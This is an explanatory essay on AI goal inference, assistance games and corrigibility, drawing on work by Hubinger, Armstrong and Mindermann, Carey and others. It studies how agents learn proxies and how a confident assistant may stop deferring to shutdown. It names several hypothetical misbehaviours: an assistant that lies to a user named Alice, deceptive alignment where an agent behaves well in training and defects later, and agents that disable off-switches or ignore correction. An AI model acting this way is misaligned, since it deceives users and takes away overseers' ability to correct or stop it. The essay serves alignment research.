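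AssistanceZero is a partial exception. Its goal head is trained directly to predict the actual house, and its designers wrote the search that acts on the prediction. Hubinger and colleagues note that this kind of design avoids part of the problem, because training penalizes a wrong prediction even when it leads to good behavior. The prediction can still be wrong in unfamiliar situations. AssistanceZero also does about as well at test time without the search, using only its policy head, an ordinary learned network.

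The training partner determines whether the policies score equally. Suppose a partner in the fruit game takes the wrong fruit 10% of the time, independently at each choice. An assistant that copies the partner's latest choice scores 0.8 points per fruit on average, while one that follows the majority of three choices scores 0.94, so training with this partner favors using more of the evidence. But "collect what the principal takes most often" is still a proxy, and it fails when the principal has misunderstood the task and is wrong most of the time.

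Expert dropout had a similar effect in the sphere world. It removed the proxy of following the partner without remembering, but left the proxy of repeating whatever order the partner had shown, which fit the new training equally well.

The last step is the weakest, because policies with equal scores needn't be equally likely to emerge. Shah and colleagues point out that the tendencies of a network and its training algorithm usually make one outcome much more likely than another. Hubinger and colleagues give several reasons why these tendencies could favor a proxy. One is that a proxy saves computation, since the agent doesn't have to work out what serves the real goal. They compare this to how evolution gave people a dislike of pain instead of a wish to spread their genes. With only that wish, a child would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly reduces its chances of reproducing twenty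 years later. Copying a partner likewise takes less computation than inferring a goal and planning for it.

Proxies may also emerge earlier in training, because a small change to the weights helps only if the parts it relies on already exist. The sphere-world agent, for example, learned to follow before it learned to remember.

### When the new problem would be smaller

Training robots to learn one relation instead of many separate goals makes their failures correlated. If a company trains 100 robots separately and each has a 10% chance of learning a proxy, about ten households get a bad robot. If it instead trains one goal-inferring robot with the same 10% chance and gives every household a copy, either all 100 households get a bad robot or none do. The average number of bad robots is ten in both cases, so goal inference reduces that average only if the single relation is easier to get right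 than a typical separate goal.

One reason to expect this is that the relation may be simple. Hubinger and colleagues consider using the length of a goal's description in bits to measure how easily training can reach it. On that measure, designers have to create situations that expose every wrong goal with a shorter description than the intended one. There are up to 1,023 descriptions shorter than ten bits and about a million shorter than 20. "Do what this person wants" could be far shorter than a list of everything that people in 100 households want, which would leave fewer wrong goals to rule out. However, "copy this person" may be shorter still, so designers can't rely on simplicity to rule it out.

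For the new problem to be smaller, the following should be true:

- Designers can create episodes in which the principal's signals and the principal's goal disagree. This is easy in a simulation, where they control both, provided they think of the right disagreements or have a program that finds them.
- The training score depends on the goal itself. If it depends on approval, "produce approval" isn't a proxy that training could remove, because it is what the designers rewarded.
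- The relation holds for new goals and new people. The Minecraft study supports this for house building, but none of its participants consistently built the wrong thing.
- People can still correct the agent after it has made a wrong inference.

Language models don't clearly meet these conditions. When researchers reversed a user's earlier choices, the reward models' scores hardly changed, so the models were making too little use of those choices. The model that learned to confirm wrong arithmetic had the opposite problem of agreeing too readily. Correcting only one of these failures could make the other worse.

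### A learned pointer to the goal

Hubinger and colleagues distinguish two ways a network can acquire information about the intended goal. Training can build the goal into what the network pursues (internalization), or the network can learn about the goal from its input, as it learns other facts about the world (modeling). A network that models the goal may still pursue something else. Such a network is *corrigibly aligned* if what it pursues is defined by a pointer to its model of the goal.

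A shopper who wants to buy whatever is on the list will buy oat milk if someone crosses out milk and writes oat milk, without any change in motive. Goal-inferring agents have to work the same way, because nobody can build the goal of a future episode into their weights. Training can shape only how the agent reads the list and whether it follows the list or something else.

The pointer can be wrong even if the agent's model of the person is accurate.

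| What the pointer refers to | When this matches the goal | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| What the person is doing | The person makes no mistakes | The person opens the wrong drawer |
| What the person said first | The person doesn't change their mind | The guests cancel and the table is already set |
| What the person will approve | The person can judge the result | A repair looks sound but isn't |
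| What earned reward in training | The score captured what the designers wanted | The score left something out |

Hubinger and colleagues mention the problem in the last row, noting that a corrigibly aligned system is correctable with respect to the training objective, which may differ from what its programmers intended.

Shah and colleagues illustrate the difference between knowing a person's goal and pursuing it with an imagined scheduling assistant. Before the COVID-19 pandemic, it learned to book restaurants for a user named Alice. During the pandemic it knows that Alice would rather have a video call, but it suggests a restaurant anyway and falsely tells her that vaccinated people can't catch the disease. The assistant would have passed a test of how well it predicts Alice's preferences. *Am I understanding the problem of fully updated deference correctly?* makes the general point that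 learning what people want is the easy step, because that information is useful even to an agent with other aims.

An agent with other aims might also hide them. Hubinger and colleagues call it *deceptive alignment* when an agent behaves well in training to avoid modification and plans to stop later. This requires the agent to have an objective that extends beyond the next change to its weights, to know that training is selecting it for some purpose, and to expect that selection to end. The fruit-game assistant, whose memory is wiped after ten moves, shows no sign of meeting any of these conditions. A large language model could easily meet the second, because its training data includes a great deal of text about how developers train language models.

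Hubinger and colleagues called their analysis speculative, and one version of the concern has since come to seem less likely. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* gives a 1–5% chance that training a model purely to predict text makes it misaligned, down from an earlier 5–10%. Its reasoning is that such training produces a predictor rather than an agent. This is encouraging for assistants that start from a pretrained model, but the estimate doesn't cover training them afterwards to earn reward from a partner, which is a different process.

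### Why behavior doesn't identify a goal

Even an agent that learns perfectly and has the right pointer may be unable to find the goal. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward $R$, which says what the person wants, and a planner $p$, which turns the reward into behavior and includes all of the person's biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy,

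$$\pi = p(R),$$

and many different pairs produce the same policy.

In the fruit game, let the right fruit be worth 1 and the wrong fruit −1. Suppose a person steps toward the lemons with probability $\sigma(\beta(R_{\text{lemon}} - R_{\text{plum}}))$, where $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped function as in the Bradley–Terry model and $\beta$ measures how strongly the person favors better options. Ana wants lemons and has $\beta = 0.7$. Ben wants plums and has $\beta = -0.7$, so he tends to choose what he likes less. Cleo doesn't care about fruit and acts from habit.

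| Person | Wants | How the person chooses | Chance of a step toward the lemons | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Lemons | Usually the better option | 80% | Collecting lemons |
| Ben | Plums | Usually the worse option | 80% | Collecting plums |
| Cleo | Neither | Out of habit | 80% | Nothing |

Each step is equally likely for all three, so the observer's beliefs about who is walking there never change. Watching someone in more situations, the usual remedy, doesn't help, because Ben's reversed choices would match Ana's everywhere.

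The same ambiguity arises with people less strange than Ben. Someone who sets the alarm for six every day and gets up at seven may want to get up at six but fail to, or may enjoy an hour of dozing. A household assistant should make the snooze button harder to reach in the first case and leave it alone in the second.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do, doesn't resolve this ambiguity. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward. Reversing both, as in Ben's case, takes hardly any extra code. Three trivial explanations are also close to the minimum length: the person acts from habit and wants nothing, the person wants to do exactly what they do, or the person wants the opposite and always fails. These are short because they contain little beyond the information needed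 to reproduce the behavior, which any explanation must contain.

A sensible explanation of a person's behavior needs a more detailed planner, meaning a model of how the person turns goals into actions. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. An accurate planner has to specify how strong this effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Without assumptions about the planner, the reward could be anything. Whatever the agent does, its shortfall under some possible reward is then at least half the largest possible shortfall.

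Christiano isolates the same difficulty in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* by imagining an agent with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. He argues that nobody knows a general way to get from this table to even a rough account of what the person wants. Better prediction only makes the agent a better imitator. To do better than the person, it has to know which of the person's actions were mistakes, and a record of the actions doesn't show which ones were. Simple assumptions about mistakes may be good enough for driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city.

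### What the training partner assumes

Meta-training avoids the ambiguity in one respect. Its designers choose the goal and the partner's behavior together, so the agent never has to divide behavior into a goal and a planner without help. But if every training partner tends to go for the right fruit, nothing in training teaches the agent to account for someone like Ben. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that goal inference needs *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. In meta-training, the designers make these assumptions when they choose a partner.

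Researchers can check some assumptions about how people make mistakes by giving them a known goal. In the Minecraft study by Laidlaw and colleagues, people built houses from plans they had been given, so the researchers could compare their recorded behavior with the goal and learn how they went wrong. This addresses the problem for tasks that researchers can assign. It doesn't extend easily to decisions such as whether to take a new job, where researchers can't assign the goal and people may disagree afterwards about what was a mistake.

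*The Specification Trap* (2025) objects to the more basic assumption that a person has a utility function at all. An assistance game includes uncertainty only about which function it is. If some values can't be measured against each other, as the philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued, the function that the agent is trying to estimate doesn't exist. This hardly matters for lemons and plums, but it matters more for an assistant that has to weigh a person's career against their family.

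### Richer signals and pretrained knowledge

In the alarm-clock example, the assistant could ask Ben what he wants. His answer would usually settle the matter, but strictly speaking it is more behavior to interpret. Because Ben could say the opposite of what he wants, his words fit two explanations, just as his steps did. Asking helps because we can reasonably assume that people mostly mean what they say, but we have no comparable assumption about what pressing a snooze button means. Response times can similarly help us infer how strong a preference is, if we have a model of how people decide.

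Words also have limited precision. Mguni and colleagues give the example of a patient who reports pain on a scale from one to ten. If true severity ranges from 0 to 1, each report covers an interval of 0.1, and more data from other patients can't show where in that interval this patient's severity lies. But the typical remaining error is only about 0.03, which may be small enough to accept. Images and other signals can carry more information, although the model has to compress these too before it acts.

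Knowledge from pretraining may be a stronger reply. People constantly judge what others want and what mistakes they make, and these judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions beyond simplicity. Language models train on text full of such judgments, including many about people who can't get out of bed. A pretrained model can therefore treat Ben as extremely unlikely from the start, while an agent trained only on fruit games would have to learn this from its partners.

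These shared assumptions have limits. Armstrong and Mindermann cite studies in which American and Indian participants explained the same behavior differently, and others in which the order of the questions changed how people described their own values. A model that learns from human judgments will also learn these disagreements. Pretraining also mainly improves the agent's model of the person, and whether the agent acts on that model still depends on the pointer.

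### Why a confident assistant stops deferring

A person who notices that an agent has inferred the wrong goal can try to stop it, so it matters whether the agent will let them. The standard model of this problem is the off-switch game, which Hadfield-Menell and others introduced in 2017. As *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) summarizes the result, a robot can have its own reason to preserve the off-switch if it is uncertain about the person's utility and treats a shutdown decision as evidence about that utility.

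A small version shows why. An assistant believes with probability $b$ that its plan is what the person wants. The plan is worth 1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong. The assistant can go ahead, or it can let the person decide whether to stop it, which gives 0. The person makes the wrong decision with probability $e$. Then

$$\begin{aligned}\text{value of going ahead} &= 2b - 1,\\ \text{value of deferring} &= b(1-e) - (1-b)e = b - e.\end{aligned}$$

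Deferring is better when $1 - b > e$, that is, when the assistant is more likely to be wrong than the person is.

| Belief that the plan is right | Going ahead | Deferring to a person who errs 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| 80% | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 95% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 99.8% | 0.996 | 0.948 |

The last row is the assistant's earlier belief about a person who walked mostly toward the lemons but wanted plums. The assistant was almost certain, and wrong. If this person says "stop", its belief falls only to 96%. It would take three objections to bring the belief below 50%, assuming the assistant counts each as new evidence. If it attributes all three to the same misunderstanding, the objections after the first change nothing.

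*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* examines three assumptions behind the favorable result: the game is played once, the person is rational, and feedback carries no penalty. In the small version, if asking carries a penalty of 0.1, the assistant should stop deferring at 85% confidence instead of 95%.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example of a programming error that learning about the person's preferences doesn't fix. A robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth $2 - 52\theta$, where $\theta$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the person knows which. In 10% of cases, a sign error makes the robot value the risky action at $2 + 52\theta$, so it prefers that action whatever it learns about $\theta$. When $\theta = 1$, the result is −50, which happens in 5% of games and lowers the average by 2.5 points. The other games can't make up for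 this loss because no game is worth more than 2.

A shutdown command doesn't help if the robot decides for itself whether to obey, because the faulty robot finds no reason to obey. If the designers hard-code the robot to obey, the person can order the safe action and shut the robot down if it chooses the other one. The average is then 0.9. The advantage disappears again if the robot can take a route on which the command doesn't work.

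### Fully updated deference and the replies

An agent can also become confident without asking anyone. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that if the agent has other sources of the same information, it may prefer to disable its off-switch, learn what it needs, and then decide. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute developed this point into the problem of *fully updated deference*, in which an agent that has already learned everything it can about what people want learns nothing new from their objections.

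Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the dispute between the institute and Russell's group at Berkeley with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favorite color. It is uncertain only about the color. Uncertainty makes an agent correctable only on the questions it is uncertain about, so this AI has a reason to listen to people about colors but none when they object to the paperclips.

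Defenders reply that an agent with the right answer doesn't need correction. *Human Control* (2023) supports this under strict conditions. An assistance-game agent shuts down when it should if it knows what the person values and has observed, it can control the shutdown, and the person never requests an unnecessary one. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) reports a debate about whether the lack of guaranteed obedience is a feature or a bug. If the agent's beliefs are correct, ignoring a mistaken order benefits the person. But a confidently wrong agent has the same reason to ignore an order, and the off-switch exists to stop such an agent.

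Another reply is that a good learner shouldn't become so certain. People change their minds, and an agent that allows for this always has more to learn from them. Carey answers that the agent would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter. Since no program can reason about all possible worlds and values, designers would have to use shortcuts, and the shortcuts would have to be free of errors too.

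An agent can also become impossible to correct long before it is certain. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, a person and a robot have stacked two blocks, and each has one more to place. The person wants both remaining blocks at the side, but the robot thinks they more likely want one at the side and one on top. If the robot starts with more than two-thirds confidence in this wrong shape, the person can't prevent the mistake. Placing a block at the side is only twice as likely under the right shape, because a person who wanted the other shape could equally have started on top. This evidence is too weak to change the robot's choice, so it places the last block on top. If the person starts on top instead, the robot completes the wrong shape by placing the last block at the side.

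The paper's remedy is for the robot to treat the person's move as a deliberate signal. A person who wanted the other shape would have started on top to avoid confusion, so the robot concludes that a block at the side means the right one. An ideally rational person can then correct the robot whatever it believed at the start. But a person who wasn't trying to signal anything could now mislead it. The paper argues that such a robot still gives people more control because it responds more strongly to what they do.

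### Keeping a trained agent correctable

For a meta-trained agent, the value of $e$ comes from its training partners. If their objections were always right, training gives the agent no reason to disregard one, and it may obey a real person's mistaken objection. If some partners raised misleading objections, the agent learns to override people when it is confident enough. Training with misleading partners therefore corrects blind following but can also weaken deference, unless the designers address the two separately. For example, they could make the partner's demonstrations unreliable in training but keep its command to stop always reliable.

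*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi) gives deference its own utility function and ranks it above those for, in order, keeping the off-switch accessible, telling the truth, having little impact on the surroundings, and doing the task. The agent therefore defers even when it is sure of the person's goal, which Nayebi proves for the off-switch game.

The proof applies to an agent that actually has these priorities. Hubinger and colleagues warn that a network trained on an objective that favors deference may not acquire that objective, for the same reason that training on random goals may not produce an agent that serves them. *The Veto Variable* attributes to Christiano the more hopeful view that rewarding deference and penalizing attempts to avoid shutdown could make willingness to accept correction stable. One way to test this would be to run episodes in which the person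 stops the agent even though it has good evidence for its plan, as long as some of them offer the agent a way around the command.
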